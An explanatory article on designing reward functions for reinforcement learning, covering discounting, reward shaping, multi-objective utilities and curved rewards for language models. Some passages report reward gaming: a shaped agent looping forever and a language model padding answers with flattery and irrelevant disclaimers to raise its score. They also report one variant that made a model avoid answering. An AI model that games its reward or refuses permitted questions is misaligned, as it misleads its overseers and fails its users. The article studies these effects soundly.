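# Reward function design in reinforcement learning: how designers' errors and imperfect rewards shape learning

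## What is a reward function, and how does it differ from what its designer wants?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error, without being shown the right moves. It receives a number after each action and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total. Engineers have used the method to play Go and poker, to cool data centres and to fine-tune language models. The rule that produces the numbers is the reward function, and a person usually has to write it. Mathewson (2024) argues in *The Reward Problem* that even in simple test problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, the reward comes from somebody's judgement of what counts as good behaviour. Reward function design means turning that judgement into a rule a computer can apply.

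### The learning loop

At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment, a description of the present situation, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, partly by chance, and the reward function gives the agent a number, the reward, which depends on the old state, the action and the new state. This repeats until the episode ends, for instance because the agent has reached its goal or run out of time. The sequence of states and actions is called a trajectory. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and learning means changing that policy. This set-up is called a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

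The agent does not try to make each single reward as large as possible. It tries to maximise the return, the sum of the rewards over the episode, in which later rewards usually count for less. If r₁ is the reward after the first action, r₂ the reward after the second, and the episode lasts T steps, the discounted return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γ^(T−1)r_T

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 1 every reward counts in full, and at γ = 0 only the next one counts. At γ = 0.9, a reward counts about a third as much as one that arrives ten steps earlier. Chance can make the same policy produce different returns in different episodes, so the agent maximises the expected return, which is the average over the episodes that its policy could produce. The value of an action in a given state is the return the agent can expect after taking it, and many learning algorithms work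 by estimating these values from experience.

Suppose a robot carries parcels through an office building, and its owner wants it to be fast, careful and sparing with its battery. The designer writes a reward function that gives −1 for every step, another −1 for every step at high speed (which drains the battery), −5 for every bump, and +20 for delivering the parcel. On one hurried trip, the robot earns the following rewards.

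| Step | What happens | Reward | Weight at γ = 0.9 | Contribution to return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drives fast down the corridor | −1 − 1 = −2 | 1 | −2 |
| 2 | Drives fast, clips a door frame | −1 − 1 − 5 = −7 | 0.9 | −6.3 |
| 3 | Drives fast, delivers the parcel | −1 − 1 + 20 = 18 | 0.81 | 14.58 |

The return is 6.28, or 9 without discounting. On a second trip the robot drives slowly, touches nothing and takes six steps, earning five rewards of −1 and then one of 19. That return is higher, at 7.12, or 14 without discounting. At γ = 0.8, however, the careful trip is worth 2.86 and the hurried one 3.92. The ranking reverses under the same reward function because the careful robot collects its +20 three steps later. For this reason Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, treat the reward function and the discount factor as a pair, because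 both are needed to rank one trajectory above another.

### Utility, task metric and reward

In principle, the robot's owner has a utility function, which scores whole outcomes by how much she values them, weighing lateness, scratched paintwork, startled colleagues and worn-out batteries together. People rarely write this function down. The task metric is a cruder measure that the designer uses to judge the trained robot, such as the share of parcels that arrive undamaged within five minutes. The reward function is the rule that scores the robot at each step during training, and the robot learns from these scores.

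These scores also apply to different things. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) describes a reward as a score for one step, a utility function as a score for a whole trajectory, and a performance metric for a policy as the average utility of the trajectories the policy produces. In reinforcement learning, the return, which is the sum of the rewards, takes the place of utility. Anyone who writes a reward function has therefore also written a utility function, whether or not they would endorse it if they saw it spelled out.

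Utility and reward differ partly because a reward function can only use quantities that a computer can obtain during training. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) start from goals for a car journey and look for a measurable substitute for each. "Minimise time" becomes the length of the trip in seconds, which is close to a perfect substitute. "Minimise collisions" becomes peak acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), which is a looser substitute because braking hard to avoid a cyclist also produces a large value.

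Even when a goal sounds exact, the designer may have to decide what counts as achieving it. DeepMind trained its Go program with a reward of zero on every move until the game ended, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. But Mathewson points out that Go players do not all agree on when a game is over and who has won, so the programmers had to choose a rule set that assigns a score to any final position.

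*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, by Booth, Knox and colleagues, notes that some task metrics do not translate into a step-by-step reward. Suppose the robot's owner tolerates one late parcel a day but not two. A reward function based only on the robot's position, speed and current parcel cannot distinguish the first late parcel from the second. The designer would have to add a running count of the day's late parcels to the state.

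### What makes a reward function aligned

An aligned reward function is one whose returns rank behaviours in the same order as the designer would. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change that ranking. But Knox warns in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* that adding a constant to every reward can change it when episodes can differ in length. If the robot's designer adds 2 to each reward, the reward for a slow step becomes +1. Without discounting, the careful delivery then earns 26, while a robot that wanders the corridors for a hundred steps and delivers nothing earns 100.

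Shi and Knox require a reward function to agree with a preference ordering over trajectories. Knox also requires it to order gambles between outcomes as the human would. In his example, a car's return is 10 for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. Those three outcomes are in the right order. But a policy that succeeds nine times in ten and crashes the tenth time has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4, which is higher than the return for staying parked, although hardly anyone would get into that car. Staying parked would have the higher return only if the return for a crash were below −90. The stricter definition is more useful, since a policy acting in an uncertain world always amounts to a gamble of this kind.

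A reward function must also do more than make the intended policy optimal. Muslimani and colleagues observe that two reward functions can agree on the optimal policy but rank the other policies differently. This matters most when an agent learns while in use, because people are affected by what it does before it reaches its best behaviour. Muslimani and colleagues also note that the person who knows what good performance looks like often has no training in reinforcement learning, so someone else has to write the reward function for them.

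### Stating the goal and teaching the agent

An aligned reward function can still be a bad one to learn from. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) separate two roles of reward: evaluating behaviour by what the designer wants, and guiding behaviour in a way that helps a particular agent learn or plan. Reinforcement learning practitioners usually use one function for both.

A very simple function is often enough for the first role. A sparse reward is zero except at rare events such as success, while a dense reward gives informative feedback at most steps. Robotics benchmarks commonly offer both. In the comparisons in *RDA* (2026), the sparse version gives 1 when the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise. The dense versions, which the benchmarks' developers wrote by hand, combine terms such as distance to the goal and penalties for losing balance. In *Zero-Incentive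 Dynamics*, Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025) define density as the fraction of all possible transitions whose reward exceeds the one that most transitions yield (usually zero). They call a task's rewards sparse when that fraction is above zero but very small, though they set no threshold. They also caution against treating density as a measure of difficulty. When they removed unrewarded moves from a small maze, its density went up, but an agent moving at random found the exit less often.

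The delivery robot's sparse reward would be 1 on delivery and 0 at every other step. A dense one might add a reward for every metre the robot gets closer to the right office. The four-part reward from the worked example falls between the two. It is non-zero at every step, but a slow step towards the office gets the same penalty as a slow step away from it, so a robot that has not yet made a delivery learns little about where to go.

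Agents tend to learn slowly from sparse rewards. OpenAI trained its agent for the video game Dota 2 on a weighted mix of signals from the game, and also tried rewarding only wins and losses. According to Mathewson, the agent rewarded only for wins and losses learned about ten times more slowly and stalled for a while midway. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar comparison for an agent that has to reach a target orientation. One reward subtracted 1 per step and added 100 at the target. The dense alternative also gave credit for the direction and size of each move. The agent with the sparser reward learned more slowly but performed just as well by the end of training, so both reward functions specified the goal adequately in that task.

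Reward shaping adds extra rewards to guide learning toward the goal, but the agent can't distinguish these hints from the goal itself because both go into the same sum, called the return. Knox gives the example of an agent that should cross a grid to a goal square as quickly as possible. A reward of −1 per step until arrival is aligned because the return is then the negative of the travel time. To help the agent learn, a designer might instead give a reward of 1 for each move toward the goal and 0 for any other move. The return then counts moves toward the goal, so the agent can get a higher return by stepping back and forth forever than by arriving.

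In their standard textbook on reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto warn against using the reward to give hints about how to do a task. The reward should communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved," they write in a passage quoted by Booth and colleagues. Practitioners seldom follow this advice, and Booth and colleagues point out that Sutton and Barto themselves make an exception when they add a bonus to the reward to encourage an agent to explore. Knox remarks that, in practice, most reinforcement learning problems have only one reward function, which already includes such hints.

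A reward function can differ from what its designer wants by choice rather than carelessness, because a different reward can train the agent better. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, built a simulated bird that looks for worms at the ends of three corridors. The designer cares only about worms eaten. The bird could not see a worm until it stood on the same square, and its observations held no record of which corridors it had just searched. When it learned from the designer's own reward, 1 per worm and 0 otherwise, it ate fewer than one worm per 100,000 steps, while a bird that moved at random ate about 600. Sorg and colleagues then searched for a better training reward and settled on one that gave most of its weight to something the designer did not care about, taking actions the bird had not taken recently in its current location. The bird trained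 on this reward ate about 7,450 worms per 100,000 steps.

In a version of the same experiments where the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of moves ahead, the substitute reward helped at intermediate planning depths. The advantage disappeared once the bird could plan eight moves ahead, enough to reach any worm from anywhere. Bratman and colleagues state the general result that an agent with no relevant limits does as well with the designer's own reward as with any other. The two jobs of a reward function conflict because real agents have limited foresight, memory and training time. How far a good training reward should depart from the real objective depends on which of these limits the agent has.

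## How are several objectives combined into one reward?

The delivery robot's owner wants speed, care and a long battery life. The reward function in the worked example combined these objectives by adding up a delivery bonus and several penalties, and the designer had to choose the size of each. By adding them, the designer also decided, perhaps without noticing, that enough success on one objective can always make up for failure on another. Other ways of combining objectives don't have this property, and they lead to different behaviour.

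### A separate reward for each objective

Multi-objective reinforcement learning postpones combining the objectives. Its reward function returns a vector, a list with one number for each objective, instead of a single number. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) defines a multi-objective Markov decision process as an ordinary one, except that the reward function returns d numbers, where d is the number of objectives. The ordinary process is the special case d = 1.

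Each objective then has its own return. If **r**₁ is the list of rewards after the first action, **r**₂ the list after the second, and so on, the vector return is

**v** = **r**₁ + γ**r**₂ + γ²**r**₃ + …

For the robot, the entries could be progress (+20 for a delivery, −1 per step), battery (−1 per step at high speed) and care (−1 per bump). Without discounting, the hurried trip from the worked example has the return (17, −3, −1) and the careful trip has (14, 0, 0). The hurried trip is better on progress but worse on battery and care, so the lists alone don't determine which trip is better overall.

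A trip with the return (14, −2, 0) is worse than the careful trip whatever the owner's priorities, because it uses more battery and does no better on the other objectives. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. Most tasks with conflicting objectives have many Pareto-optimal policies, each a different compromise. To choose among them, the designer needs a utility function u, which turns the list **v** into a single number. This step is called scalarisation.

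### Weighted sums

The simplest utility function is a weighted sum, also known as linear scalarisation:

u(**v**) = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

With weights of 1 for progress, 1 for battery and 5 for care, the hurried trip scores 17 − 3 − 5 = 9 and the careful trip scores 14. These are the undiscounted returns from the worked example, so its reward function is a weighted sum of these three objectives.

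Weighted sums are popular because weighting the rewards at each step and then adding up the steps gives the same result as adding up each reward over all the steps and then weighting the totals. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) explain in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that this turns the problem into an ordinary one with a single reward, which any standard algorithm can handle. They add that a weighted sum may fail to capture the behaviour people want.

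Suppose the robot serves an office building with a north wing and a south wing, and the two objectives are the numbers of parcels it delivers to each wing in a day. If it stays in one wing, it delivers 10 parcels there and none in the other. If it serves both, it delivers only 4 to each because it loses time crossing the building. The policies of staying north, staying south and serving both score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4).

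No choice of weights selects the split policy. If the north wing has weight w and the south wing has weight 1 − w, the north-only policy scores 10w, the south-only policy scores 10(1 − w), and the split policy scores 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4. Either w or 1 − w is at least one half, so one of the single-wing policies always scores at least 5. Using weights that don't add up to 1 doesn't change the ranking, because it multiplies all three scores by the same amount.

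On a graph with deliveries to each wing on its own axis, a straight line joins (10, 0) to (0, 10) and passes through (5, 5). The split policy lies on the side of that line closer to zero, and no weighted sum scores a point there above both ends of the line. If crossing the building took less time and the robot could deliver 6 parcels to each wing, any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would select the split policy. Whether a weighted sum can select a compromise depends on how much the compromise reduces performance on each objective, which the designer often doesn't know before training.

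### Utilities that favour balance

A utility equal to the lower of the two scores selects the split policy, because that policy gets 4 and each of the others gets 0. This utility is non-linear, meaning it isn't a weighted sum of the scores.

Vamplew and colleagues describe two gentler alternatives from research on fairness. The generalised Gini welfare function sorts the scores from lowest to highest and adds them up, giving the lowest score the largest weight. A wing's weight therefore depends on where its score ranks. Nash social welfare multiplies the scores together and, for two objectives, takes the square root. It ranks options the same way whatever units the scores use, so the ranking doesn't change if the south wing starts counting its parcels in crates of ten.

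| Policy | Parcels (north, south) | Equal weights of 0.5 | Lower score | Gini, weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North only | (10, 0) | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| South only | (0, 10) | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Split | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Non-linear utilities are also useful when there is only one reward. In *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew and colleagues imagine a mining company that has promised its customers a certain amount of ore. The utility is the market value of everything mined, minus a contractual penalty and the estimated damage to the company's reputation if the total falls short. The last tonne needed to fulfil the contract is therefore worth far more than the next one. For an agent that should gather enough of a resource and then stop, they suggest using the negative of the distance between the total and a target, so that gathering too much lowers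 the score just as gathering too little does.

### Averages over many days and results on each day

A robot could also flip a coin every morning, serving only the north wing on heads and only the south wing on tails. Each wing then receives 5 parcels a day on average, so the expected return is (5, 5). The lower of these averages is 5, which beats the split policy's 4. But one wing receives nothing each day, so the lower daily score is always 0, and its average is also 0.

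The two calculations apply the utility at different points. In the first, the designer averages the returns and then applies the utility:

u(E[**v**]), the scalarised expected return

In the second, the designer applies the utility to each episode's return and then averages the results:

E[u(**v**)], the expected scalarised return

E denotes the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. With a weighted sum, the two quantities are always equal, so there is no need to distinguish them in ordinary reinforcement learning. With a non-linear utility, they can rank policies in opposite orders, as in the coin flip example.

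If the parcels are stationery and can wait, the owner cares about the average over the month, and the coin flip is a good policy. The split policy is better for medical samples that spoil overnight, because each day has to go well. Vamplew and colleagues likewise recommend using the utility of expected returns when the average over many episodes matters and the expected utility when each episode matters, and they note that the two may need different learning algorithms. Knox and colleagues define a performance metric as the average utility of the trajectories a policy produces, which is an expected utility.

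### Single steps and totals

A designer who wants a non-linear utility might apply it to each reward as it arrives, but this changes the objective from the utility of the total reward to the sum of the utilities. Suppose the utility is the square root, so that each extra unit of reward adds less than the one before. If it is applied to each reward, an episode with rewards of 4 and 4 scores 2 + 2 = 4, which is better than the 3 + 0 = 3 for an episode with rewards of 9 and 0. If it is applied to the total, the first episode scores √8 ≈ 2.83 and the second scores √9 = 3, so the second is better.

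| Rewards | Square root at each step, then add | Add, then square root |
|---|---|---|
| 4, then 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 | √8 ≈ 2.83 |
| 9, then 0 | 3 + 0 = 3 | √9 = 3 |

Applying the utility at each step favours episodes that spread their reward evenly over time, but the owner may simply want the larger total. With the lower-score utility, this mistake would make training useless. The robot delivers one parcel at a time, so each delivery's reward is (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the lower entry is always 0. Every policy would therefore score 0, including the split policy. For this reason, Vamplew and colleagues insist that a non-linear utility be applied to the accumulated returns and never to the rewards of a single step.

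If the designer instead waits for the total before giving a reward, the agent may go a long time without feedback. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley gave an example in a 2022 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety. The goal is to maximise one objective as long as another reaches a threshold. The second objective may pass the threshold halfway through an episode and fall below it again later, so the final score is unknown until the end. A program outside the agent has to add up the separate objectives, and the agent receives a reward of zero until the last step. Such sparse rewards usually slow learning.

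### Why the agent has to remember what it has earned

A non-linear utility also changes what the agent needs to know when it acts. Vamplew and Foale (2026) show this with a two-step problem in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, adapted here to the two wings. In the morning, the robot delivers 4 parcels to either the north or the south wing, picked at random. In the afternoon, it chooses a wing and delivers 4 more there. The utility is calculated separately for each day and equals the lower of the two wings' totals.

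A robot that remembers the morning goes to the other wing in the afternoon and scores 4 every day. A robot that acts only on its present state (noon, in the mail room) cannot tell which wing still needs mail. Whatever rule it follows, even a random one, it picks the wrong wing half the time and scores 0 on those days, so it averages 2.

An ordinary agent can ignore past rewards because they add the same amount to every option. If the robot has already earned 4, all its possible totals are 4 higher, so the best next action doesn't change. Many learning algorithms depend on this when they estimate the value of a state as the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state, a relation called the Bellman equation. Under a non-linear utility, past rewards can change which action is best. Delivering a parcel to the south wing adds a full point if the north wing is ahead, but nothing if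 the north wing has received none.

The usual remedy is to add the rewards earned so far to the agent's description of its situation. At time t, the agent acts on the augmented state

(s_t, **r**₁ + γ**r**₂ + … + γ^(t−1)**r**_t)

where s_t is the ordinary state and the second part is the running total for each objective. Some problems don't need it. In an environment without chance, for instance, a fixed policy always arrives at a given state with the same running total. The same is true when all rewards come at the end of the episode, since the total is zero until then. Even so, some algorithms need the total to choose actions in an environment without chance.

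Designers can sometimes add extra rewards to the ordinary reward to guide learning without changing the best policy. Vamplew and colleagues warn that the best policy may change, however, if a non-linear utility is applied to the sum. They suggest treating the extra rewards as a separate objective.

### Rewards after deployment

Vamplew and Foale point out that an agent with an augmented state, unlike an ordinary agent, still needs rewards after training ends and its policy is fixed. The policy depends on the running total of rewards, so the rewards have to be computed for as long as the agent is in use.

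This is not a problem in a video game or in online trading, where the software that computed the rewards in training is still available. It is harder with robots, whose rewards in training may come from equipment they don't otherwise use. Engineers have trained robots to fold clothes, open doors and handle liquids using thermal cameras, motion-capture systems and accelerometers that measured success but were not part of what the robot perceived. An ordinary robot can leave the laboratory without this equipment, but one that needs a running total of its rewards must keep it, and will act on a wrong total if a sensor fails. Training in simulation causes the same problem when the reward depends on simulator variables that cannot be measured in the physical world.

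Vamplew and Foale propose training a reward model, a program that predicts the reward from the old state, the action and the new state. This should be fairly easy, because training has already produced many correct examples. But a reward model predicts averages, which can hide information the agent needs. In the morning of the two-wing problem, the real reward is (4, 0) or (0, 4), but the model predicts (2, 2). A robot that relies on this prediction reaches noon with a running total that never occurred in training and doesn't show which wing received nothing.

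Suppose the robot could instead begin the day with a mixed round that always ends with 3 parcels in each wing. A robot that can observe its rewards should refuse, because it can score 4 without the mixed round, but one that has only predictions should accept, because it would otherwise average 2. The best policy is therefore different for an agent without real rewards, and Vamplew and Foale advise designers who expect to lose the rewards at deployment to train the agent on the reward model's predictions from the start. This difficulty arises only when each episode matters. When the utility applies to expected returns, earlier work already recommended using a running total of expected rewards, which a reward model can supply.

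### Is a single number enough?

One argument against keeping objectives separate is that every utility function ends in a single number anyway. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which supports this argument, holds that any goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues, including Sutton, went further and proposed that maximising such a reward could produce intelligence and all its abilities. To reduce its hunger, for example, a squirrel must recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead its rivals. Similarly, a Go program rewarded only for winning learned to balance attack against defence without a separate objective for either.

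Silver and colleagues write that a single reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives", as well as trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk.

Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley replied that a weighted combination may be unable to reach the best compromise, as with the (4, 4) policy. They also objected that an agent trained on a single combined reward learns only about that combination. If the robot's battery ages and the owner starts to care more about saving power, the robot must relearn from new rewards, and it behaves badly in the meantime. An agent that has learned a separate return for each objective can apply a new utility function to what it already knows. Silver and colleagues had called multi-objective learning a special case, but Vamplew and his co-authors argue that single-objective learning is the special case, in which the list of objectives has one entry.

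Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley were most concerned about safety. Silver and colleagues had described an agent that earns 1 point for each round pebble it collects and eventually learns to persuade people to help it, or to found a company that collects pebbles. This reminded Vamplew and colleagues of the thought experiment in which a machine built to make paperclips does so at the expense of everything else. They want separate objectives for safety, law and ethics to constrain the main objective. They concede that multi-objective methods usually need more computation and that far fewer researchers have worked on them.

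The need to relearn after priorities change is a practical objection, and it remains even if a single number can express every goal. The missing compromise is an objection to weighted sums, but Silver and colleagues also mention attitudes to risk, which a weighted sum can't represent. That leaves the question of whether some other single reward could always express the designer's goals.

#### Tasks that no step-by-step reward can express

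In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied which tasks a designer can convey to a learner through a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. A task could be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. For each of these kinds, they proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can express.

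One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid. Bob can go left, right, up or down, and Alice doesn't mind which, as long as he never turns. Bob's state is his position. If always going left and always going up are both optimal, then left and up must both be optimal moves on any square where Bob might make them. A path that alternates between them is therefore optimal too, which Alice wanted to rule out. In a smaller example with two states and two actions, the task is to use a different action in each state. A reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes it optimal to use the same action in both states.

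Such cases aren't rare. Abel and colleagues randomly chose sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions. They treated each set as a task and checked whether a reward could make all the acceptable policies equally good and all others worse. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the 200 sampled tasks were impossible to express. The share that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike, and rose when those policies had to be better than the rest but not equally good.

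They also found an efficient method that takes a task and an environment and returns a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. The method needs a complete description of the environment, which designers of real systems rarely have. A single reward may also fail across several environments even when each has a suitable reward of its own.

#### The conditions under which one number suffices

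Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, asked what a goal must be like for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between gambles, where a gamble gives each possible history of observations and actions some probability. They proved that a reward function can represent these preferences if and only if they meet five conditions:

- Completeness: for any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
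- Transitivity: someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: someone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin flip between A and C to a coin flip between B and C, and the same holds for any other odds.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step.

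The first four are the classic conditions of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They guarantee a utility function whose average ranks every gamble correctly. The fifth is new, and it makes it possible to calculate that utility one step at a time:

u(step t followed by history h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Here r(t) is the reward for the step, and γ(t) is a discount factor that may differ from step to step. Bowling and colleagues also published a version of the theorem in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

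The robot's two wings show what the conditions rule out. Suppose each day counts separately and its utility is the lower of the two wings' totals. An afternoon in the north wing and an afternoon in the south wing are equally good on their own, since each leaves the other wing with nothing. After a morning in the north wing, though, an afternoon in the south wing is better by 4 than another in the north wing. The fifth condition rules this out, because multiplying the original difference of zero can't produce 4.

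Adding the day's running totals to the state solves the problem, since the designer can then reward the robot for each increase in the lower total. The first parcel of the day gets a reward of 0, because the other wing still has none, and the first parcel for the other wing gets 1. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the lower total at the end of the day, and they are less sparse than a single reward at the end. A single number is then enough for the reward, as long as the agent and the reward function both have access to the totals.

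No such repair exists if the owner cares about the lower of the two long-run averages. The north-only and south-only policies each score 0, but a coin flip between them scores 5. Under the independence axiom, a mixture of two equally good gambles is as good as either one, so no single reward can represent this preference as an expected sum, no matter how much of the past it takes into account.

Goals that limit an average can also violate independence, as Bowling and colleagues show. Suppose the owner wants as many deliveries as possible with no more than one bump a day on average. A fast policy makes 10 deliveries a day with 2 bumps, and a slow policy makes 6 with none. The owner prefers the slow policy because the fast one exceeds the limit. If the robot rests on half the days, the fast policy averages 5 deliveries and 1 bump, which is within the limit, while the slow policy averages 3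 deliveries. The owner now prefers the fast policy, even though both policies were mixed with the same days of rest.

Bowling and colleagues conclude that such goals fall outside what the hypothesis means by goals and purposes. A supporter of multi-objective learning can answer that limits on averages are common in engineering, and that a definition that excludes them is too narrow. The disagreement is about whether a reasonable goal must satisfy independence. Completeness can also be disputed, since some people may have no settled preference between, say, justice and mercy, which is different from being indifferent.

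The theorem also explains Abel and colleagues' examples. The task of using a different action in each state violates the fifth condition, and later work by Abel and others showed that a richer state removes the problem. Another of their examples distinguishes between policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues exclude this example from the start because the two policies produce identical histories.

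### Soft versions of the lower score

Even when a suitable reward exists, the designer still has to choose a utility. The lower-score rule, also called maximin, is a harsh one. It gives no credit for improving any objective except the worst, and with dozens of objectives an agent would ignore nearly all of them at any given moment. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, looked for a compromise between maximin and a plain sum. They pass each objective's score x through a curve and then add up the results. Their most successful curve has two parts:

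f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x > 0

f(x) = 1 − e^(−x) if x ≤ 0

The logarithm, ln, makes each additional gain count for less, while the exponential makes each additional loss count for more. The split policy now scores 2 × ln 5 ≈ 3.22, ahead of the north-only policy's ln 11 ≈ 2.40. A score of −2 on any objective contributes −6.39, and another objective would need a score of about 594 to offset it. The function is called "split-function exp-log loss aversion", or SFELLA. Loss aversion is the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain.

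Smith and colleagues tested SFELLA in four small grid worlds where the agent had to complete a task and, as a separate objective, avoid damage. In the Breakable Bottles task, the agent carries bottles along a corridor and may accidentally drop one whenever it holds two. A dropped bottle breaks and can't be recovered. They compared SFELLA mainly with an agent that first brings the damage objective up to a fixed threshold and only then pursues the task. They ran each combination 100 times, with 5,000 training episodes per run, and found that SFELLA learned faster than the threshold method on Breakable Bottles.

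Later experiments by the same three researchers showed that this advantage was limited. In three of the four worlds, including Breakable Bottles, both agents performed equally well by the end of training, so SFELLA's benefit was fewer mistakes during training. In the fourth, where the agent has to push a box without trapping it in a corner, the threshold method did better overall. In some Breakable Bottles runs, the threshold agent's progress on the task stalled at around episode 2,000 and recovered only at around episode 4,000. It probably stalled because the agent had little incentive to finish the task while random exploration kept putting the damage objective at risk. When the researchers rounded the scores before applying SFELLA, which hid small changes from the agent, its performance on Breakable Bottles got worse. This supports the idea that continuous feedback on both objectives had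 helped.

The shape of the curve for gains also mattered. In another small world, an agent had to maintain its supplies of food and drink and could also collect gold. The researchers compared SFELLA with an older curve, −e^(−x), which can never rise above zero however large the gain. When gold was most valuable, the SFELLA agent spent about 258 of the last 5,000 steps collecting it, and the agent with the older curve spent 40. In exchange, the SFELLA agent gave up a little food and drink. An agent that simply added the scores did badly in the version with only food and drink, where it settled on one and neglected the other.

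These environments are tiny, and the results depend on units. Multiplying every damage penalty by 100 worsened SFELLA's performance on Breakable Bottles. A designer who uses a curved utility therefore still has to choose weights, because the scale of each objective determines where its scores fall on the curve.

The experiments also applied the curve to the agent's learned estimates of future return rather than to each finished episode's total. Those estimates are averages, so this is closer to the utility of expected returns than to expected utility. The same results may not hold for a designer who needs every episode to go well.

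### Curved rewards for language models

Developers usually want a chatbot's answers to be both helpful and harmless. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns from their choices to score answers. Developers often train one reward model for each quality and add up the scores. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, object that a plain sum can give a useful but dangerous answer the same score as one that is acceptable on both counts. For example, an answer that scores 5 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness gets a total of 2, and so does an answer that scores 1 for each.

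Their remedy comes from economics. The Inada conditions describe how satisfaction should depend on the amount of a good such as bread: more is always better, each extra piece adds less, and the first piece matters enormously to someone who has none. The version they chose for their main experiment transforms a score r as follows:

f(r) = ln(r − τ + 1) if r > τ

f(r) = β(r − τ) if r ≤ τ

The threshold τ marks a satisfactory score, and β sets how steeply the penalty grows below it. They searched a small set of values and chose τ = 0 and β = 2. They transformed only the harmlessness score. The dangerous answer then gets 5 − 6 = −1 and the acceptable one gets 1 + ln 2 ≈ 1.69. Below the threshold, this function is much milder than SFELLA. A harmlessness score of −3 lowers the total by 6 points here and by about 19 under SFELLA, so a very helpful answer can still outweigh some harm.

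The method is easy to use because the reward models score each answer once, when it is complete, so there are no earlier rewards to track and scoring by step is the same as scoring the total. Because the transformation applies to each answer separately, training maximises the expected utility. This suits a setting where one harmful answer matters even if the average answer is safe.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained one version of Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, with the transformed reward and another with the plain sum. They used a larger Gemma model to compare the two versions' answers. On harmlessness, the version trained with the transformed reward won 75% of the comparisons that had a winner, but this overstates the effect because 55% of all comparisons were ties. If a tie counts as half a win, its score is 61%, where 50% would mean no difference. Its score on helpfulness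 was 52% by the same measure, so the gain in harmlessness came with no visible loss of helpfulness.

The version trained on the plain sum had also learned to inflate its scores by ending answers with "I hope this helps!" and smiley faces, and by adding irrelevant disclaimers. In one example from a workshop version of the paper (Maura-Rivero and colleagues, 2026), a user asked how to check a surge protector, and the model asked for clarification and then said that it was not a doctor.

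The researchers also tested the two halves of the transformation separately. Each row of the table compares one variant with the plain sum, and ties count as half a win.

| Variant | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Ties on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both halves | 61% | 52% | 55% |
| Logarithm above the threshold only | 57% | 27% | 82% |
| Steeper penalty below the threshold only | 57% | 59% | 52% |

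The logarithm alone made the model much less helpful, because the model began to avoid answering questions. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that flattening the reward for very harmless answers leaves more room to pursue helpfulness. The steeper penalty alone improved both helpfulness and harmlessness, and made the model more helpful than the full transformation did. The evidence therefore supports punishing bad scores more heavily, but it is weaker for making increases in good scores count for less and less. The paper reports that the results are somewhat sensitive to the chosen settings, and it doesn't test the method on larger models.

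## Why is it hard to set the trade-off between objectives?

A designer who has settled on a weighted sum still has to choose the weights. In the delivery robot's reward function, the penalty is 5 for a bump and 1 for a step, so without discounting the robot earns more reward by taking up to four extra steps to avoid a bump. But its owner cares about how many bumps the trained robot will cause, and the weights alone don't determine that.

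### Why a weight is a poor guide to its effect

A weight is hard to interpret without knowing the unit of the term it multiplies. Knox and colleagues set out the reward functions of ten research projects on self-driving cars, including one that came with CARLA, a driving simulator. That reward function gave 1 for each metre of progress and subtracted 0.00002 times the collision damage, which they describe as a number from 0 to 1. The penalty for wrecking the car therefore equalled the reward for a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. A crash also ended the trip, so the car lost the reward for the rest of the route. That loss was a much bigger deterrent than the penalty, but it shrank to almost nothing near the destination.

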